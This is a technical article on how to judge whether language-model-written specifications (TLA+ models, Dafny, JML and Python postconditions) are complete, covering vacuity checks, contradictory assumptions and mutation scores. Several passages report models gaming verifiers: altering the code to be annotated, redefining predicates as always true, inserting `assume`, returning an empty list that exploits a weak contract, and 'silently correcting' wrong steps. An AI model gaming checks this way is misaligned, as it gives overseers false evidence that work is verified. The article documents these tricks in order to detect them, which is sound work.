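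Claude Sonnet's TLA+ model of ZooKeeper's leader election contains two smaller errors of this kind. In the code, a server keeps one vote per sender, so a new vote overwrites the old one. The TLA+ model keeps both votes in a set, a common textbook pattern, and so reaches states that the real system never does. The second error is in how a server handles a message from a later election round. The code advances the server's round counter and then processes the message, but the TLA+ model ignores the message, so it never reaches states that occur in every real election. Extra states can cause false alarms, but missing states are worse for finding bugs, because TLC can't find a bug in a state it never visits.

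### Why conformance needs a second check

A high conformance score is not enough either, because replaying logs shows that the TLA+ model permits what the system did during those runs, but not that it forbids anything else. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action that lets a server vote for any candidate. The action reproduces every recorded election but also permits votes that the code would never cast. The logs also miss code that never ran. The SIGOPS article describes a SysMoBench run in which an action for one of the locks had no score because the program hadn't used it.

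Property checking and conformance checking each catch some problems that the other misses, so their scores need to be read together. For one of the compiler-generated systems, a distributed queue, the statement-by-statement agent produced TLA+ models that satisfied 100% of the properties but reproduced 0% of the code's actions, with each of the four language models.

Specula, an agent system from some of the same researchers, uses both checks as feedback. When a log doesn't fit the TLA+ model, the agent repairs the model, and TLC then checks the repaired version against the protocol's invariants. For the database Kudu, the agent made a log fit by letting a server overwrite the end of its list of entries unconditionally. TLC exposed the bad repair by finding that a delayed message could then delete an entry the servers had already agreed on. On five systems with hand-written properties, Claude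 Code with Opus 4.8 reached 70% conformance on its own and 100% with Specula.

Small differences in these scores can accompany large differences in usefulness. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula still scored 90% on both conformance and properties for those five systems, but it found only 10 of the 62 bugs it found with Opus 4.8. Even an incomplete TLA+ model can be useful, since the language models in the original SysMoBench study reproduced known bugs in five systems.

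### Obvious and subtle properties

SysMoBench leaves open whether language models can choose good properties. In March 2026, the TLA+ teacher Hillel Wayne argued in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* that they mostly can't. By his count, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now mention Claude. He examines one project as typical of what beginners get. Its specification in Alloy, another modelling language, permits an import if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. It then checks that signed data may be imported, and that unsigned data may not be imported if the policy forbids it. Both follow directly from the definition. In the project's TLA+ specification, one action sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block" in the same step, and the property is that `decision` is "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true.

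Wayne calls such properties obvious. They fail only if someone forgot a condition or didn't update a variable. Subtle properties, which are the main reason for using formal methods, fail because of how threads interleave or because a mistake has consequences several steps later.

Wayne also considers a counterexample, a property that another engineer, Cheng Huang, obtained with AI help. It requires that a read never return a version of a piece of data older than one already committed, which means comparing events at different points in the history. Wayne suggests this worked either because the system already had a full specification in another language or because Huang is an expert. If getting good properties takes an expert, language models help beginners much less. However, Wayne and a client had recently failed to get Claude to write a good property about progress, even with explicit instructions.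 He warns that his article might be out of date by June.

In July, Cheng, Su and colleagues reported that Specula, which generates its own invariants, had found 249 bugs in 48 systems. Model checking exposed 200 of them, typically after about nine steps, and many required a rare order of events, so the invariants were clearly not all obvious. But Specula directs its agent to look for particular kinds of property and requires it to cite evidence for each one, which a beginner using a chatbot doesn't do.

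Most of Specula's invariants (87%) cite the implementation or its comments as evidence, while 20% cite documentation or research literature. Relying on the code helps when a system deliberately departs from the standard protocol. Standard Raft requires a committed entry to be in permanent storage, but MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed while it is still only in memory. The agent found this choice in the project's history and used a weaker invariant. If the developers had weakened the guarantee by accident, the same reasoning could have led the agent to specify the bug as a requirement.

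### Why completeness is harder to judge

A function's postcondition is complete if it permits only acceptable pairs of input and output. For a system that keeps running, the specification is a set of properties, and it is complete if every infinite run that satisfies all of them is acceptable. A single property can be weak as long as the others exclude the unacceptable runs it permits, so judging completeness requires looking at the whole set.

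Most properties that people write are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Suppose two processes share a printer, with requests r0 and r1 and grants g0 and g1. The safety property `G !(g0 & g1)` forbids granting both at once, but a system that never grants anything satisfies it. To exclude that system, the specification also needs liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Here they are `G (r0 -> F g0)` and `G (r1 -> F g1)`. The three properties still permit a system that grants the printer to each process in turn forever, requested or not, so a user who wants to rule that out needs a fourth.

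Safety properties made up 99.1% of the invariants that Specula generated. Specula checks progress mainly by looking for deadlocks, which are states from which no further step is possible. This detects a system that freezes, but not one that keeps taking steps without ever granting a request.

Liveness is also harder to test. A single state with both grants refutes the safety property, but no finite log can refute `G (r0 -> F g0)`, because the grant might still come. TLC has to find an endless run, such as a loop, in which a request is never granted. Whether such a run counts as a violation depends on fairness assumptions, which rule out postponing certain steps forever. Without them, a run in which a thread never gets its turn is a violation. If they are too strong, they can exclude real failures. Language models often get them wrong. For the simplest lock in SysMoBench, Cheng, Tang and colleagues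 traced 68 of 70 liveness violations to faulty fairness assumptions. A liveness property may also hold vacuously, only because no request ever occurs in the model.

Missing properties can also cause parts of a program to be left out of its TLA+ model. A model that included every detail would have too many states to explore, so Specula keeps only the behaviour that its invariants depend on. For a hash map shared by several threads, it left out the hash function because no invariant concerned it. Checking this model therefore cannot reveal a fault in the hashing, however many states TLC explores. Measures of which parts of a program the properties constrain can help find missing properties, but only for parts that the model includes.

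## Rejecting specifications that verify because they say nothing

Some generated specifications are so weak that they can be rejected without scoring. Misu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the Java specifications their verifier accepted had no postcondition. A specification is vacuous if programs satisfy it for a trivial reason, such as a missing postcondition, or because its assumptions contradict each other. The checks below catch the most common cases and take little more work than running the verifier.

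| Question | How to check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Are the code and any clauses the user supplied unchanged? | Compare them with the originals | A helper definition that the model rewrote to be always true |
| Did the verifier really prove everything? | Search for constructs that make it skip a proof, such as `assume` | Tricks that are not on the search list |
| Does a postcondition constrain the result? | Search for one that mentions the result, then ask the solver for an output that it rejects | A postcondition that rejects only a few outputs |
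| Does a placeholder program fail? | Replace the body with one that returns 0 or an empty list, and verify again | A postcondition that permits other wrong outputs |
| Can any input satisfy the precondition? | Try an input known to be valid | A precondition that excludes other valid inputs |
| Can the verifier prove `false`? | Add `assert false` after the assumptions and calls | A contradiction that the solver doesn't find |

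If a function modifies an array instead of returning a value, the postcondition should mention the array's final contents.

### Changed code and placeholder programs

Models change the input they were asked to annotate often enough to justify the first check. Misu and colleagues found altered code in 5.6% of the verified Java specifications, usually in the method body. In the VeriFast study, Fan and colleagues judged that the models preserved the behaviour of the source code in 91% of cases and the meaning of the contracts in 92%.

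*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes Dafny code and proofs for a given contract and runs such checks in every round. It first confirms that all the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses are still in the file. It then rejects `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a fact without proof, and three markers that exempt code from checking. Once Dafny accepts the file, a second language model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true, which leaves the wording of the original clauses unchanged but makes them require nothing. The check on the original clauses should also look for new preconditions on the function itself, because adding `requires false` leaves every original clause in place.

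A placeholder program tests what a specification's clauses mean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) contains a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates. It requires the result to be in ascending order, and requires that a number x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every x, so the condition holds. A language model submitted a program that exploits this by always returning the empty list. The specification mentions the result and rejects some wrong outputs, so a text search doesn't find the flaw, but a placeholder program does.

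Breen and colleagues ran this check on their benchmark of 250 programming problems. No placeholder verified. Their tool could make a program that returned a constant or an empty value in 234 cases, and none of those programs verified either. However, a language model had flagged 14 of the specifications for errors of meaning, which the researchers then fixed. One draft represented a set of chosen objects as a sequence but did not forbid choosing the same object twice. A program that returns a constant is unlikely to reveal a gap like that.

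### Contradictory assumptions

A verifier can prove anything from assumptions that contradict each other. *Rule Sanity Checks*, from the documentation of Certora's verifier for blockchain programs, describes a rule that assumes both `x > 2` and `x < 1` and then asserts that `f(x)` equals 2. The assertion passes whatever `f` does. Automatic tools produce such contradictions too. In tests by Misu and colleagues, most of Houdini's verified specifications had preconditions that no valid input satisfies.

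Certora detects this problem by appending `assert false` to each rule. If the verifier can prove that assertion, no run that satisfies the assumptions reaches it. The check also finds contradictions that are not visible in the assumptions themselves. In another of Certora's examples, a rule deposits an amount and then transfers it, using the same transaction details for both calls. The deposit fails unless the transaction carries money, but the transfer fails if it does, so no run reaches the assertion.

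Checking each contract separately is not enough either. Dafny (2023) gives the example of `Find`, a search function that has not been implemented yet. It takes a list, a value to look for and two positions, `start` and `end`. The precondition requires only that both positions be smaller than the list's length, and the postcondition states that the result `i` lies strictly between them.

Many inputs satisfy the precondition, and some `i` satisfies the postcondition whenever `end` is at least `start + 2`. But if a caller searches the list [42, 43] from position 0 to position 1, the postcondition requires an integer strictly between 0 and 1. No such integer exists, so Dafny can then prove any statement about the result. If `Find` had a body, Dafny would fail to verify it, but without one Dafny assumes the contract holds. Contracts for external or unwritten code therefore need this check most.

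Dafny can check for contradictory assumptions with the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`. The solver reports which facts it used in each proof, and if the statement to be proved is not among them, the proof would have worked for any statement. The option adds about 30% to verification time. It can miss contradictions, because the solver's list may include facts that the proof did not need. Failing to prove `false` is also weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent, since the solver may have stopped before finding a proof. A concrete run that satisfies all the assumptions shows that they are consistent.

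Language models can introduce a contradiction while translating. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave eight systems steps from mathematical arguments to translate into the proof language Lean, some of them deliberately wrong. One wrong step went from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51, although 5 × 9 is 45. Kimina, a model specialised in such translation, produced a theorem that Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write as follows:

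```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the hypothesis `h` is never true and the false conclusion can be proved from it. When the step had the right value, 45, Kimina made x a real number.

Cornish and colleagues use the term "silent correction" for translating a wrong step into a true formal statement. To measure it, they took 12,784 steps from correct solutions, had a language model make each one wrong, and ran an automatic prover on the translations. All four specialised translators made many silent corrections. On the three harder of the four problem sets, Goedel, which was also the best at translating correct steps, made them most often. Training a translator to produce provable statements may well encourage silent correction. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT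 5.2, did it less.

Checking for contradictions would catch Kimina's theorem, but not a translator that replaces 51 with 45. To catch both kinds of error, someone generating a program specification could borrow the method. They would alter the requirement so that it is wrong, generate a specification from it, and check whether the correct code still verifies. If it does, the specification has not captured the altered part of the requirement.

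### Vacuity detection for temporal properties

A system in which no request ever arrives vacuously satisfies `G (request -> F answer)`, even if it has no way of answering. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) quotes a 1997 report in which IBM's Haifa laboratory said that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. According to IBM, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

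Vacuity detection replaces one part of the formula and checks the system again. If the system satisfies the formula whatever we put in place of that part, the part was irrelevant to the verdict. We don't have to try every replacement, because for a part that occurs only once, the most demanding one is enough:

- Replace `F answer` with `false`. The result, `G (request -> false)`, means that no request ever arrives. If the system satisfies it, the original formula held vacuously.
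- Replace `request` with `true`. The result, `G (true -> F answer)`, means that answers keep coming forever. If the system satisfies it, the requests made no difference.

The correct replacement depends on where the part is in the formula. Making the right side of an implication harder to satisfy makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, so the replacement there is `false`, which can never be satisfied. Making the left side easier to satisfy has the same effect, so the replacement there is `true`, which requires the system to satisfy the right side at every step. In general, `false` replaces a part under an even number of negations and `true` replaces a part under an odd number, counting the left side of an implication as one negation.

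A positive result still needs interpretation. A printer that keeps granting each process a turn forever satisfies the second formula, with grants as answers, and its designer may have intended that. But if no request ever arrives, the check hasn't tested whether requests are answered, and the usual remedy is to correct the model of the environment.

Parts that occur several times in a property are harder to test. For "if p is true now, it is true at the next step", replacing both occurrences of p together can give a different result after someone adds an unrelated variable to the system's description. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition of vacuity that avoids this problem. It agrees with the simple test for single occurrences, so replacing one occurrence at a time also avoids the problem. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats vacuity as a defect of the properties themselves, so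 checking for it doesn't require a system. This suits properties that a language model wrote before any system existed.

The same idea works for assertions about code. If `x` is an unsigned integer, `(x < 0) => (x >= 5)` always passes because `x` is never negative. Certora reports an implication if its left side is always false or always true, or if its right side is always true. These checks are part of Certora's advanced mode. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode flags some rules that are fine.

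### Verified code without a postcondition

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how far a verification rate can mislead when nobody runs such checks. They distinguish three failures:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts the proof, but the contract does not refer to the specification.
- The contract refers to the specification, but the specification does not capture the requirement.

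In systems that keep the specification and the implementation in separate Dafny files, a binding test can detect functions whose `ensures` clauses never refer to the specification. A function passes if at least one of its `ensures` clauses names a predicate or function that the specification file defines. The test only reads the program's text, so it takes less than ten milliseconds.

They applied it to their reproduction of a 2025 system by Li and colleagues, in which a language model writes Dafny code that Dafny verifies and compiles to Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three collections of short programming tasks:

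| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Accepted by Dafny, of all attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Any postcondition, of those accepted | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Passes the binding test, of those accepted | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

These low rates probably reflect the prompt more than Opus's ability. The prompt, taken from Li and colleagues' paper, includes an example function with no postcondition, followed by a test program full of `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Opus followed the example, so for about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny proved facts such as termination but no general statement about the result. Most of the programs were still correct, judging by HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed.

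The 1.9% also understates how many contracts had some content. The binding test rejects meaningful clauses such as `ensures r == 2 * x` because they don't refer to anything in the specification file. The 5.3% with any postcondition is a better estimate, although some of those postconditions may be trivial.

The binding test can err in the other direction too. Vempaty and colleagues describe a contract for the maximum of a list that passes the test but permits any non-negative result. In Dafny it could look like this:

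```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

Dafny accepts this program, which returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. The placeholder check would show that the contract is too weak, because the program is a placeholder.

Vempaty and colleagues' system, VCG, runs the binding test inside its repair loop, so every function it delivers as verified has passed. In an earlier audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the test. Some programs that VCG fully verified still failed hidden tests: 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) on MBPP-Rust, a collection of basic tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on the LeetCode problems in VeriContest.

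An incomplete specification is only one possible cause of these failures. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from Dafny to Rust, the test harness or the tests could also cause them. Slow code could too. In *AxDafny*, 89 of 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems failed the competition's tests, all 89 because they ran out of time or memory, which their contracts did not limit.

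Passing the hidden tests does not show that a program's contract is good. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed, only 535 (40.7%) also passed further checks, which included comparing the precondition with a reference and running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

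## Changing the program to see whether the specification notices

The placeholder check replaces a function's whole body with something trivial, so it detects only very loose contracts. Program mutation instead makes many small changes to the code. Each change produces a mutant, and a good specification should reject every mutant that behaves wrongly. Software testers have long judged test suites in the same way, by checking whether the tests fail when the code is broken.

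### How to compute a mutation score

1. Choose mutation operators, which are rules for changing code. A typical operator replaces `<` with `<=`, replaces a number with 0, or deletes a statement.
2. Apply one operator at one place to make one mutant. Repeat this for every place that fits, and discard invalid mutants, which don't compile.
3. Remove equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program.
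4. Check each remaining mutant against the unchanged specification. If the check fails, the specification has killed the mutant.
5. Divide the number of kills by the number of mutants that the check could decide:

mutation score = killed / (all mutants − invalid − equivalent − undecided)

A mutant is undecided if, for example, the verifier times out. Tools differ in how they treat the last two terms of the formula, which can change the score substantially.

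In a loop that finds the maximum of a list, replacing `if a[i] > m` with `if a[i] >= m` gives an equivalent mutant, because the change only overwrites `m` with an equal value. No correct specification can kill this mutant, so counting it lowers the score without revealing a gap in the specification. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, but a filter can remove common harmless changes. Keeping only mutants that fail at least one test removes all the equivalent ones, but also any wrong programs that the tests don't expose.

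A mutant can also behave differently from the original program and still be correct, for example by listing the elements that two arrays share in a different order. Counting this mutant as a missed fault would favour specifications that require an order nobody asked for. If the original code has a bug, a mutant might repair it, and a specification that describes the buggy behaviour exactly would score higher for rejecting the repair.

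### Failed proofs and violated assertions

There are two ways to check a mutant. The first is to run the verifier on it. If the verifier accepts the mutant, it has proved that the changed program satisfies the specification, so the specification is incomplete unless the change was harmless. A kill is weaker evidence, because a proof can fail for many reasons. Even if the contract is loose, the change may have broken a loop invariant, as with SpecSyn's mutants.

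The second way is to run the mutant on test inputs and evaluate the postcondition each time. A single violation kills the mutant. This needs no proofs or invariants, so it also works for languages such as Python, and every kill comes with a concrete result that the postcondition rejected. However, a mutant can survive because no test triggers the fault. A mutant can also be killed by one input even though the postcondition accepts its wrong results on all the others.

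### A worked example

Misu and colleagues tried the first method on `changeCase`, the function mentioned earlier that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. In outline, it looks like this:

```
char r = ' ';
if (c > 'z')        r = c;
else if (c >= 'a')  r = (char)(c - 'a' + 'A');
else if (c > 'Z')   r = c;
else if (c >= 'A')  r = (char)(c - 'A' + 'a');
else                r = c;
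return r;
```

They compared three specifications. The empty one requires nothing. The weak one is the model-written contract whose precondition excludes inputs such as "+" and whose postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital. The exact one fixes the result for every branch. Here are four possible mutants and what each specification does with them:

| Change | Effect | Empty | Weak | Exact |
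|---|---|---|---|---|
| `c >= 'a'` becomes `c > 'a'` | "a" stays "a" | survives | killed | killed |
| `c > 'Z'` becomes `c >= 'Z'` | "Z" stays "Z" | survives | survives | killed |
| The last `r = c` disappears | "+" becomes a space | survives | survives | killed |
| `r` starts as "x" instead of a space | none | survives | survives | survives |

The mutation tool Major made 33 mutants of the function. The empty specification killed 3 of them (a score of 0.09), the weak one killed 12 (0.36) and the exact one killed 31 (0.94).

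The empty specification should have scored zero, since it permits every behaviour. Its three kills came from the verifier OpenJML failing to prove a range check in the mutated code, which is unrelated to the specification. Anyone who counts failed proofs as kills can measure this background by scoring an empty specification first. The exact specification did not kill two mutants because they are equivalent to the original program, so 0.94 is the highest score a correct specification can reach here. Someone who doesn't know this might keep trying to strengthen a specification that is already complete.

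The score is also a poor guide to repairs. Dropping the weak specification's precondition fixes one of its two defects but raises the score only from 0.36 to 0.39, and the one additional kill is another failed range check. The third mutant in the table suggests why. Removing the precondition permits "+" as an input again, but the postcondition still accepts any result for it. The improvement becomes visible only after someone repairs the postcondition too. If that repair makes the postcondition wrong, the original program no longer verifies and there is no score.

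### FormalBench and its completeness rate

Misu and colleagues took their scoring rule from FormalBench, a benchmark of 700 Java programs for which models must write specifications from the code. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) defines the benchmark's completeness rate as the share of mutants for which OpenJML returns anything other than success, so timeouts count as kills. A filter first removes equivalent mutants. It seems to work well, since a manual check of 232 remaining mutants from 20 programs found only 3 that were equivalent.

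CodeLlama-34B had a completeness rate of 100%, but the rate covers only specifications that verify, and the model had written one that verified for only a single program, 0.1% of the tasks. With two worked examples in the prompt, it did plainly better, writing specifications that verified for 5.3% of the programs, but its completeness rate fell to 60.3%.

Wang and Sun address this by also giving every program without a verified specification a score of zero. They ran GPT-5.2 on 699 of the programs in several ways:

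| | GPT-5.2 alone | With SpecGen | With Wang and Sun's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs verified | 10.7% | 41.6% | 74.0% |
| Average score of verified specifications | 85.7% | 64.0% | 52.1% |
| Average score, counting the rest as zero | 9.2% | 26.7% | 38.5% |
| Specifications that score 75% or more | 60 | 157 | 177 |

The average score of verified specifications falls as the systems verify more programs. Wang and Sun attribute this to the programs that previously failed, and the rising number of high-scoring specifications supports this explanation. But 148 of the 517 specifications from their system killed less than a quarter of the mutants, compared with 50 of 291 for SpecGen. We can't tell from the totals whether these weak specifications are all for newly verified programs or whether some programs got a weaker specification than before.

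The completeness rate agrees fairly well with human judgement when it is used to rank specifications. Le-Cong and colleagues had people label 20 specifications. The 8 labelled complete averaged 0.91, and the 12 labelled incomplete averaged 0.77. Misu and colleagues found that the rate had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of 55 specifications, even though only 27% of the kills came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. The rate is less useful for judging whether a single specification is good enough, since a specification can kill three quarters of its mutants and still be incomplete.

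### MutDafny and existing Dafny specifications

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied mutation to 794 Dafny programs that already had specifications. About three quarters came from real projects, including Amazon's encryption toolkit and a model of the Ethereum virtual machine. The tool made 118,458 mutants, or 2.7 per line of code, and ran Dafny on each. Unlike FormalBench, it leaves timeouts out of the score.

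On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants. The rate across all mutants was 72%, because programs with many mutants tended to score lower. Of the 30,459 mutants that survived, nearly two thirds were in code without its own postcondition. A missing postcondition is often harmless in Dafny, where people commonly leave small helper functions without a contract and specify the methods that call them.

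To find out why the other mutants survived, Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and inspected all 284 surviving mutants in methods with postconditions, which took one person eight hours. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original, 77 exposed a weakness in the specification, and 50 were inconclusive. At the same pace, inspecting all 11,035 such survivors would take over 300 hours. Amaral and colleagues therefore recommend running the tool on new code as developers write it. The tool took 22 minutes per program on average, though half the programs took between 2 and 13 minutes.

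The 77 useful mutants came from five incomplete specifications. One is for inserting a value into a binary search tree. Its contract requires the result to be a valid search tree but does not require it to contain the new value, so a function that returns the old tree satisfies it. Three others are for functions that compare two arrays, for instance to find the elements they share. Each requires every element in the result to belong there but allows elements to be missing, so the empty list is always acceptable. The fifth is for summing all common divisors of two numbers, and it lets the program leave some of them out.

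A language model generated four of the five programs whose specifications Amaral and colleagues call real-world. Only the tree appears to be a person's work, so the sample gives little idea of how often people write incomplete contracts. It does suggest that mutation finds gaps readers miss. The researchers who generated those four programs had noticed one of the weaknesses by reading, others had since reported two more, and the last was new.

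A surviving mutant also shows where the specification may leave the code unconstrained, so mutation can serve as a form of coverage.

### Mutation scores for postconditions written by models

In their 2023 work nl2postcond, Endres and colleagues introduced the measure for postconditions written by language models. The models worked from descriptions of 164 small Python problems. The researchers scored each postcondition by running it on faulty solutions to the same problem, using an average of 775 tests per problem. GPT-4's correct postconditions caught 85% of the faulty solutions on average, and 35% of all its postconditions caught every faulty solution to their problem.

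Asking GPT-4 to describe only one aspect of the function, instead of everything, raised the share of correct postconditions from 63% to 77%, but the correct ones now killed only 52% of the faulty solutions. In a sample of 900 postconditions from this simpler prompt, those with an arithmetic equation killed 89% of the faulty solutions on average, those with an arithmetic bound 34%, and those with a type check 27%. Nearly half the postconditions contained a type check, and fewer than a fifth contained an equation.

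### PostcondBench

Zhang and Zhai extended the method to code from real projects with PostcondBench, which has 420 tasks, half in Python and half in Java, from 121 open-source projects. The functions average 30 lines, and the existing tests run 99% of those lines. Each function has about 24 mutants, some from standard operators and some from GPT-4o-mini, which rewrote conditions, loop headers and function calls. They kept only mutants that fail the project's tests, so no equivalent mutants remain.

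The benchmark checks postconditions at run time. A set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds in every test of the original function, and as complete if it is correct and also kills every mutant.

Models attempted each task in three settings. In the first they received the code without comments. In the second they received the function's signature and its comment, along with the rest of the file without any function bodies. In the third they received both code and comments. The table shows the share of first attempts that were correct, followed by the share that were complete:

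| Model | Code only | Text only | Code and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% / 29% | 43% / 18% | 52% / 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% / 23% | 59% / 15% | 65% / 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% / 11% | 18% / 6% | 24% / 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% / 6% | 9% / 4% | 12% / 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% / 5% | 10% / 3% | 12% / 5% |

All five models date from 2025, so the scores themselves are probably out of date. The gap between correctness and completeness is more informative. Claude wrote correct postconditions more often than GPT-5, but GPT-5 wrote complete ones more often, so anyone who needs complete specifications would choose the wrong model if they ranked by correctness alone. More attempts did not close the gap. With five attempts per task, averaged over the settings, Claude wrote at least one correct set of postconditions for 82% of tasks and at least one complete set for 29%, compared with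 80% and 45% for GPT-5.

Giving the models text as well as code made almost no difference, but taking the code away made the specifications from both of the stronger models much less complete. This is partly because the benchmark creates mutants by altering the original code and treats that code as correct, which gives an advantage to models that can see it. The benchmark cannot measure the main benefit of working from text, which is that the specification may conflict with code that is wrong.

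Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which a correct set from GPT-5 or Claude had missed a mutant. In 78% of them the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely, and in 16% they left part of an object's state unconstrained. The remaining 6% lacked a safeguard and crashed on the mutant's output instead of rejecting it. The loosely constrained values were often plain numbers or strings. For a function that computes the distance between two points, Claude required the result to be a non-negative decimal number that is zero exactly when the points are equal. One mutant starts the sum of squares at 1 instead of 0, so it returns √26 instead of 5 for the distance between (0, 0) and (3, 4). Claude's clauses accept √26, while GPT-5's postcondition rejects it because it includes the distance formula.

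A test with two equal points would have killed this mutant under Claude's clauses too, because the mutant returns 1 for equal points instead of 0. The clauses would still have accepted every wrong distance between different points. A set of clauses that kills all its mutants may therefore still be incomplete.

Incorrect postconditions had a more easily fixed cause. In 54% of the 50 that Zhang and Zhai examined, the model had misused the specification language, for example by referring to the earlier value of a variable that did not exist before the function ran. With a short grammar guide in the prompt, 81% of Claude's sets of postconditions were correct but only 28% were complete, so unfamiliarity with the notation is evidently not the main obstacle to completeness.

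Longer functions were much harder. Working from the code, Claude wrote complete postconditions for 39% of functions under 20 lines, 21% of those with 20 to 39 lines, and 8% of longer ones. Real projects are probably also harder than the benchmark. Its builders left out 87 of 297 sampled Python functions and 24 of 234 Java functions because the specification language could not express what was needed or experts found a complete postcondition too hard to write.

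### Which mutants resemble real faults

A mutation score is informative about real mistakes only if the mutants resemble those mistakes. Endres and colleagues argue that standard mutation operators are inadequate for this because they change one or two symbols at a time, whereas a programmer may get a problem wrong by using an entirely different loop or library call. So they had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem 200 times and kept the solutions that failed the tests. Because this produced few faulty programs for some problems, they also asked for 200 solutions with a deliberate error.

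The accidental errors were harder to detect. In the sample of 900 postconditions, the average score was 46% on all the faulty programs but 32% on the accidental ones. The score for type checks fell from 27% to 14%, while equations still detected 82%. A score based on deliberate errors can therefore make weak postconditions look better than they are.

Amaral and colleagues instead looked for operators in programmers' past mistakes. They examined 1,475 Dafny project changes whose descriptions suggested a bug fix, and reversed the fixes to get ten new operators, which they added to 30 from tools for other languages. The new operators replace one variable with another of the same type, swap two arguments or neighbouring statements, or make the program call the wrong function.

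Specifications killed 67% of the mutants from the new operators and 73% of the others. Amaral and colleagues treat the difference as a reason to use operators tailored to Dafny, but a low kill rate can also mean that more mutants are equivalent to the original program. For example, swapping two statements often doesn't change what a program does, and 60% of those mutants survived. The inspected sample is better evidence for the new operators, which made only 18% of all mutants but 25 of the 77 that exposed a weakness. Of those 25, 14 came from replacing one variable with another. The advantage is still uncertain because these numbers come from only five weak specifications.

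PostcondBench allows a direct comparison of mutants from operators and mutants from a model. If Zhang and Zhai had used only one kind, more sets would have counted as complete:

| Share of sets judged complete | All mutants | Operators only | Model-written only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.5% | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.7% | 29.4% | 22.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% |

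Model-written mutants were the harder test for GPT-5 and Claude, while operator-generated mutants were harder for Llama and the two smaller models. Each kind exposes gaps that the other misses, and adding more mutants of one kind can't make up for leaving out the other, so it makes sense to use both. Adding mutants has less effect once there are enough of them. With a random tenth of the mutants, 33% of GPT-5's sets counted as complete. With four fifths, the figure fell to 26%, and the last fifth hardly changed it.

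Real bugs can't replace mutants in the score, although using them would avoid the question of whether mutants resemble real bugs. As Zhang and Zhai point out, a bug fix usually leaves only one faulty version of a function, which isn't enough to measure how much a specification constrains. Earlier research suggests that tests which detect mutants also tend to detect real faults, but it is less clear whether the same is true of specifications.

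In a separate experiment, Endres and colleagues tested model-written postconditions on 525 historical bugs from large Java projects. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it held in every test of the repaired code and failed in at least one test of the faulty code. Two models, each given two prompts and writing ten postconditions per function for each prompt, together caught 64 bugs, or 12%. One of these bugs was in a mathematics library function that reverses the direction of a line. The faulty version kept only about ten digits of precision, so it violated GPT-4's postcondition that the new direction must equal the old one with its sign changed.

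GPT-4 alone caught at most 47 (9%) of the bugs with one prompt. With the same kind of prompt, its correct postconditions had killed more than half of the faulty solutions to the small Python problems. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Java functions are harder to specify and many of the postconditions for them did not compile or were incorrect. Still, a high score on small programs is weak evidence of how many bugs the same model's postconditions would catch in a large project.

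## Testing the specification on right and wrong outputs

A mutation score reflects more than the contract, since it also depends on the loop invariants or on whether a test triggers each change. A simpler method leaves the program out. We fix one input and one output, and ask whether the specification permits the pair. Doing this for a few right outputs and a few wrong ones gives two scores:

correctness score = right outputs permitted / right outputs tested

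completeness score = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tested

Wrong outputs are also easier to get than wrong programs, since altering a right output takes one line of code.

### Scoring the postconditions for a maximum

Take [5, 3, 7] as the input for "return the maximum of a non-empty list". The right output is 7, and all four postconditions from the earlier table permit it. For wrong outputs, we can change 7 by one and by two in each direction, and add 0:

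| Postcondition | 6 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0 | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | permits | permits | permits | permits | permits | 0/5 |
| The result is at least every element | rejects | permits | rejects | permits | rejects | 3/5 |
| The result is an element of the list | rejects | rejects | permits | rejects | rejects | 4/5 |
| The result is an element of the list and at least every element | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | 5/5 |

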